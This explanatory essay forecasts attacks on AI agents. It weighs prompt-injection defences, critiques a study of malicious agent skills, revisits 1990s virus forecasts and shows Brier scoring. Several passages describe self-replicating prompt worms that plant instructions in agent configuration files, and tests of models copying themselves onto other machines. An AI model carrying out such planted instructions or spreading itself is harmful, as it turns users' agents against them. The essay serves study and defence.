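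In the researchers' tests, an agent completed 77 percent of tasks with this protection and 84 percent without it. The loss is greater for requests that nobody can plan in advance, such as "read my landlord's email and do what it asks". Newman acknowledges this kind of work but argues that every technique so far either seriously restricts how people can use the agent or only makes attacks harder.

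Under a simpler rule, an agent's privileges would drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. David C takes this rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that reads customers' complaints couldn't issue refunds, since customers can't issue refunds to themselves. The company would be safer, but it would need a person to do part of the job it bought the agent for.

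Neither approach helps much with skills. Li and colleagues note that a skill file consists entirely of instructions, so there is no data to separate out. The user can only judge whether the skill's author is trustworthy, or limit what the agent may do while using the skill.

#### What this does to the dates

The difference hardly affects the forecast of about a 45 percent chance that blocking unverified skills will become standard by the end of 2029, because a product can check whether someone has approved a skill without having to interpret its text.

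The possibility that a block never comes matters far more for a default block on strangers' instructions in web pages and emails. The median wait for the older blocks on main routes was 21 years, which assumes that a block comes eventually. If there is a one-in-three chance that it never comes, because agents would lose too much of their usefulness, the block must have arrived in three quarters of the remaining cases for its overall chance to reach 50 percent. At a constant yearly chance, that takes twice the median wait, or 42 years. The one in three is a guess, but even a moderate chance that the block never comes delays the forecast date by decades.

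Limits on what an agent may do after reading text from a stranger could become standard much sooner, because they don't require the model to recognise an attack and companies can start with the most dangerous actions, such as payments.

### Did skills mature in three months?

Liu and colleagues claim that malicious skills reached in three months a level of sophistication that took browser extensions years. If that were right, a forecaster should shorten most of the lags in the older histories severalfold. The claim rests on sorting the 157 malicious skills into three levels:

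| Level | Rule | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | One or two harmful techniques, with no evasion and no undocumented features | 25 (15.9%) |
| Intermediate | Three or four techniques, or any evasion, or any undocumented feature | 122 (77.7%) |
| Advanced | At least five techniques, with both evasion and undocumented features | 10 (6.4%) |

Evasion here means disguised code or hidden instructions. An undocumented feature is anything the skill does that its description wouldn't lead a user to expect. Liu and colleagues say the large middle group resembles browser extensions in about 2012, roughly two years before advanced attackers began targeting extensions on a large scale.

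The word "or" makes the intermediate level very wide. A crude skill that sends passwords to an address its description doesn't mention counts as intermediate because it has an undocumented feature. Of the 157 skills, 115 had such a feature and so couldn't be rated basic. Most malicious software conceals what it does, so much of it would probably be rated intermediate on this scale, whatever its age.

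Liu and colleagues don't apply their three levels to browser extensions from 2012 or any other year, and the study they cite to show the resemblance dates from 2022. Without matching counts, nobody can tell whether extensions took two years to reach this profile or had it from the start.

A single snapshot from January 2026 also cannot show that skills developed over time. Liu and colleagues looked for a trend by comparing the skills' registry numbers with their sophistication, and found none. Attackers may have brought methods they had already used elsewhere, which would be evidence of an experienced criminal industry rather than rapid maturing.

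The publisher that released 85 of the 157 skills also dominates the result, and Liu and colleagues don't report the levels of its skills separately. If all 85 were intermediate, only 37 of the other 72 were, so the intermediate share would be 51 percent without that publisher, compared with 77.7 percent for all 157 skills.

Finally, the three-month figure depends on the start date. If we count from March 2023, when agents reached the public, the interval is about 2.8 years, longer than the 2.2 years or less that Chrome extensions took to reach their first mass event.

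The dates alone still support a narrower adjustment. Several publishers were distributing malicious skills within three months of the skill format's release, while the first known attack through Chrome extensions came about two years after extensions launched. When a company adds a new kind of add-on to agents that people already use, a forecaster should expect the first attacks within months rather than years. The lags on older platforms are still a better guide for an entirely new kind of agent that has few users and nothing yet worth stealing.

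## How earlier predictions turned out

By 1990 experts were forecasting the growth of computer viruses with much the same methods that people now use to forecast attacks on agents. Enough time has passed to check those forecasts and some of the recent ones about agents.

### Tippett's forecasts of 1990 and 1991

Peter Tippett made two numerical forecasts about computer viruses while running a software company in Cleveland, before he became president of ICSA. In 1990 he expected viruses to affect up to 8 million PCs, "directly or indirectly", within two years, and warned that the costs might exceed $5 billion to $10 billion over five years, according to Tech Monitor. Early in 1991 he predicted that most companies with 400 or more PCs would have a virus attack once a month by the end of that year, as *Computer virus infections continue to grow, multiply* (Ziegler, 1991) reported.

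Tippett had worked in biological research and reasoned that computer viruses multiply exponentially, as biological ones can. His company had just surveyed 150 companies and government agencies with more than 400 PCs each, and 26 percent had at least one infection in January 1991. If infections occur independently, that is about 0.3 infections per organisation per month. For his prediction to come true, the rate had to rise a little more than threefold by December, which seemed possible.

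IBM's records show that the forecast was much too high. Kephart and White found about one incident per 1,000 PCs in the last quarter of 1991. At that rate, a company with 400 PCs would have had an incident every seven or eight months, and a company would have needed about 3,000 PCs to have one a month. IBM's sample was better protected than most companies, but Dataquest's survey of ordinary businesses gave a similar rate for the third quarter (0.82 per 1,000 PCs, against IBM's 0.90).

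The forecast of 8 million is harder to judge because of its wording. "Up to" allows any smaller number, and "indirectly" could include someone who queued for antivirus software before March 6, 1992. If Tippett meant infected PCs, his figure was probably far too high. Kephart and White estimated that an incident at a poorly protected organisation infected three or four PCs. Even at the incident rate of late 1991, infecting 8 million PCs in two years would have required a world total of 250 to 330 million, far more than existed. A forecast should define its event precisely enough that people who disagree about the forecast would still agree on whether it came true.

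#### Where the reasoning failed

Tippett believed that every virus would keep growing exponentially until about 20 percent of computers were infected. In IBM's records, Stoned and Joshi were still growing, but a straight line fitted their growth at least as well as an exponential curve. Bouncing Ball had been steady for two years, and Brain was nearly extinct.

IBM had told Ziegler in 1991 that people shared software less widely than Tippett assumed. That assumption was Tippett's main error, because a virus spreads more slowly when people share software locally.

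The surveys of the time also mixed the spread of existing viruses with the arrival of new ones. If ten viruses each cause five incidents a quarter, and ten new viruses then do the same, incidents double although no virus is spreading any faster. Tippett's model described copies of a single virus, so it couldn't explain a rise that came partly from people writing new viruses.

A short doubling time made all this worse. In two years, 800 infected PCs become about 8 million if the number doubles every 1.8 months, the rate given in an early survey by Tippett's company, but 3,200 if it doubles every 12 months, the rate Kephart and White measured for 1991.

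Tippett later made the opposite mistake. Just before macro viruses arrived, he thought the virus problem was levelling off, so discounting every alarming forecast would have been no safer than believing them all.

### What IBM expected in September 1995

White and colleagues presented their forecast at a conference in Boston on September 20–22, 1995. They wrote that "prophets of doom in this field have poor track records". Their own previous forecast had done well, which gave them some standing to make this criticism.

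In 1994 they predicted that boot viruses would become more common and file viruses, which infect programs, rarer, because Windows 3.1 was spreading. Windows often failed to start on a PC with a file virus, so the owner had to fix the machine and removed the virus in the process. With a boot virus, Windows usually ran normally and the owner noticed nothing. By the second quarter of 1995, boot viruses caused nearly 90 percent of incidents, up from about half a few years earlier.

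The same explanation fitted older viruses. Brain infected only diskettes, and it faded once people started their PCs from hard disks. Stoned began on 5.25-inch diskettes and spread through the A: drive, so it declined as PCs switched to 3.5-inch diskettes. White and colleagues concluded that changes in computing had more influence than antivirus software on which viruses spread worldwide. Their conclusion is more credible because their employer, IBM, sold antivirus software.

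They then predicted that if computing stayed the same, file viruses would remain rare and dozens more boot viruses might become common. If people exchanged more over the Internet and less on diskettes, boot viruses would decline and file viruses would recover. They also said that viruses written for networks could become a growing problem, and that defences might have to respond faster than people can.

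White and colleagues were right about diskettes and networks, because email had overtaken floppy disks as a source of infections by 1999. But they didn't mention macro viruses, although the macro virus Concept had appeared two months before the conference.

#### Why a good model missed Concept

White and colleagues used the incidents a virus had already caused to estimate how fast it spreads. The latest full quarter in their figures ended in June 1995, and Concept appeared in July, so their data did not include it. They also sorted viruses by whether they hid in the boot sector or in a program file, which left no group for a virus in a document. When they considered the Internet, they thought about people exchanging programs, but office workers would mostly email each other documents.

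Hearing about Concept in time might not have helped. The prevalence of Form, the most common virus of 1993, had taken more than a year to start rising noticeably. Anyone who judged Concept by that example would have expected a slow start, but it reached thousands of machines in less than a year.

Still, their main idea, that changes in computing decide which viruses spread, was a useful guide. By that reasoning, a word processor that runs programs hidden in documents was an important change, and researchers had discussed macro viruses since the 1980s. A forecaster could have allowed for a new kind of attack without knowing which kind it would be.

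One way to decide how much a forecast should allow for new kinds of attack is to count how often the leading kind has changed. Between 1995 and 2000 it changed twice, from boot viruses to macro viruses and then to worms written in scripting languages. That rate of 0.4 changes a year gives a 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent, chance of at least one change in any year. This is probably too high for a normal year, because those five years were unusually eventful. Even a 15 or 20 percent chance would justify raising the upper limit on the forecast of victims in late 2027, since the forecast's range is based only on known attacks.

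### Newman's quiet period

Newman wrote *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* shortly after the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. At the time, Newman knew of no real attacks on agents except a few research papers with hidden text asking AI tools for a good review, and expected this "attack-free grace period" to be shorter than the one PC users had.

It had already ended before the conference, when the altered version of Amazon Q went out in July 2025. The s1ngularity attack followed on August 26. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the manipulation of people.

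Newman was right that the quiet wouldn't last, but the forecast gave no date, so it could hardly have been proved wrong. It is more instructive that Newman, a careful writer on the subject, missed an attack that was already public, because unreported attacks are even harder to know about.

A lack of reported attacks is strong evidence of safety only where people are looking hard for attacks and would publish what they found. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that attacks are under way, and a 30 percent chance that someone would have reported one by now if they were. If no one has reported an attack, the forecaster should lower the first figure only to (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5), or about 41 percent.

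### Is there an agent worm yet?

Lemmer-Webber (2026) made a bolder forecast on March 5, 2026, in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*. The main evidence was the Cline attack, in which one hijacked agent led to the installation of another. Lemmer-Webber also predicted that the first major worm would start in an open-source project that used AI to review or write code, use credentials found on developers' machines to spread to other open-source projects, and vary its methods from one attack to the next.

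To judge this, a forecaster needs a definition of an agent worm. A reasonable one has three conditions:

- The victims never agreed to a test.
- Each time the worm spreads, a hijacked agent does something without which it wouldn't have spread.
- The worm passes from one victim to a second and on to a third without further help from the attacker.

The Cline attack fails the third condition because the installed agents did not spread the attack further. SANDWORM_MODE was a worm that planted instructions for coding agents, but it used the agents to collect keys, not to spread. According to reports, ChainDrop and the TanStack attack spread through stolen credentials and faults in release systems, without needing a hijacked agent.

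None of these attacks qualifies as an agent worm in the wild, but a smaller or poorly documented one might, so the entry for the first such worm should be "unknown". A large one had probably not become public by August 18, when Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, still described it as one form the first big AI hack might take. Miessler expected the conditions to be right in late 2026 or early 2027, once capable open models were available and many people had AI reading their email.

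Lemmer-Webber's deadline depends on what "months" means. If it means six, the deadline passed in September 2026 and the forecast probably failed. If it means up to twelve, the forecast is open until March 2027. The description of the worm was more accurate than the timing, since the npm worms of 2026 did spread through open-source projects using stolen credentials. But Shai-Hulud had done the same in September 2025, so predicting this took little foresight. At least one later attacker also reused an old payload unchanged instead of varying the method.

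#### Worms in the laboratory

Researchers have built several worms that use AI, and headlines can give the impression that attackers already have them. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits two earlier demonstrations, Morris II and Prompt Infection, with showing that instructions can copy themselves between AI applications. It adds that letting an agent read something can be more dangerous than letting it write, although concerns about tampering usually focus on writing.

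The worm built by Zhang and colleagues gets an agent to save the worm's instructions in the agent's main configuration file. Whenever the agent restarts, it loads that file, carries out the instructions, and passes them to other agents it meets. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) covers a study by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL of text that spreads through similar files. In the study, a one-paragraph warning to the agents cut the spread to almost nothing, although an attacker who knew about the warning could try to write text that gets past it.

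OpenAI found self-copying instructions with GPT-Red, its internal system for attacking its own models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the instructions into their own emails and files, but only in simulations.

Other laboratory worms carry their own AI model. The one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) looks for a weakness in each new machine, breaks in and starts a copy of itself there. Single attempts often failed, but the copies kept trying until an attempt succeeded. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a test on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Of the open models tested, only GLM-5.2, a fairly large Chinese model, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

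| Experiment | Whose AI does the work | Agent exploitation if it happened in the wild? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The victims' | Yes |
| "Mind viruses" (The Hacker News) | The victims' | Only if the text turned agents against their users |
| GPT-Red (Cross) | The victims' | Yes, if the instructions did harm |
| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* | The attacker's | No |
| Anthropic's test (Nolan) | The attacker's | No |

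### Forecasts that can be scored

Anthropic's researchers also estimated that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. His objection is a good reason to doubt that such a worm would succeed outside the laboratory, but the forecast concerns only what a model can do in the test.

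An exact version of the question might be whether an open model with at most 30 billion parameters will reach all eight machines in at least four of five trials by December 31, 2026. A headline about AI copying itself onto televisions would be a poor substitute, because Anthropic ran a model on 15 cheap TV boxes but tested spreading on the cloud computers.

Earlier predictions gave probabilities less often than deadlines. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed a small group of security experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about worms that attackers build with AI's help. The survey doesn't cover agent exploitation, but it shows how a condition can make a forecast impossible to score.

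Respondents estimated the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 under two scenarios. In the first, AI stopped improving. In the second, AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop exceptionally powerful attacks within three months. The median estimate was roughly three times as high in the second scenario. AI did improve, and Halstead and Righetti don't think the second scenario has occurred, so neither estimate can be checked against events in 2026.

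The survey also asked when AI would reach that level, a question that doesn't have the same problem. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because models became much better at developing attacks in 2026.

#### The Brier score

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave "yes" an 80 percent chance on the small-model question will score 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

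The score can also test the method of carrying lags over from older technologies. Applied in March 2023, its formula would have given these chances that agents would have their first mass event by each date:

| Mass event by | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 15% | No | 0.02 |
| March 2025 | 28% | No | 0.08 |
| March 2026 | 39% | Yes | 0.37 |

The average score is 0.16, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent and the 0.33 for ruling the event out each time. The score is the same whether the first mass event was s1ngularity in August 2025 or Cline in February 2026, since both fall between the last two dates. This is weak support for the method because the three questions concern a single event, and hindsight may have influenced the definition of a mass event.

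Under this score, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30 percent chance, reporting 30 percent gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting 10 percent to sound confident, or 50 percent to sound cautious, raises the expected score to 0.25, which is worse.

A numerical forecast can be scored the same way once the forecaster divides it into yes-or-no questions. For example, an 80 percent range of 330 to 110,000 victims a month, with equal chances of missing on either side, implies a 10 percent chance of more than 110,000. That 10 percent forecast will score 0.01 if the true number is lower and 0.81 if it is higher. It can be scored only if someone has counted the victims.
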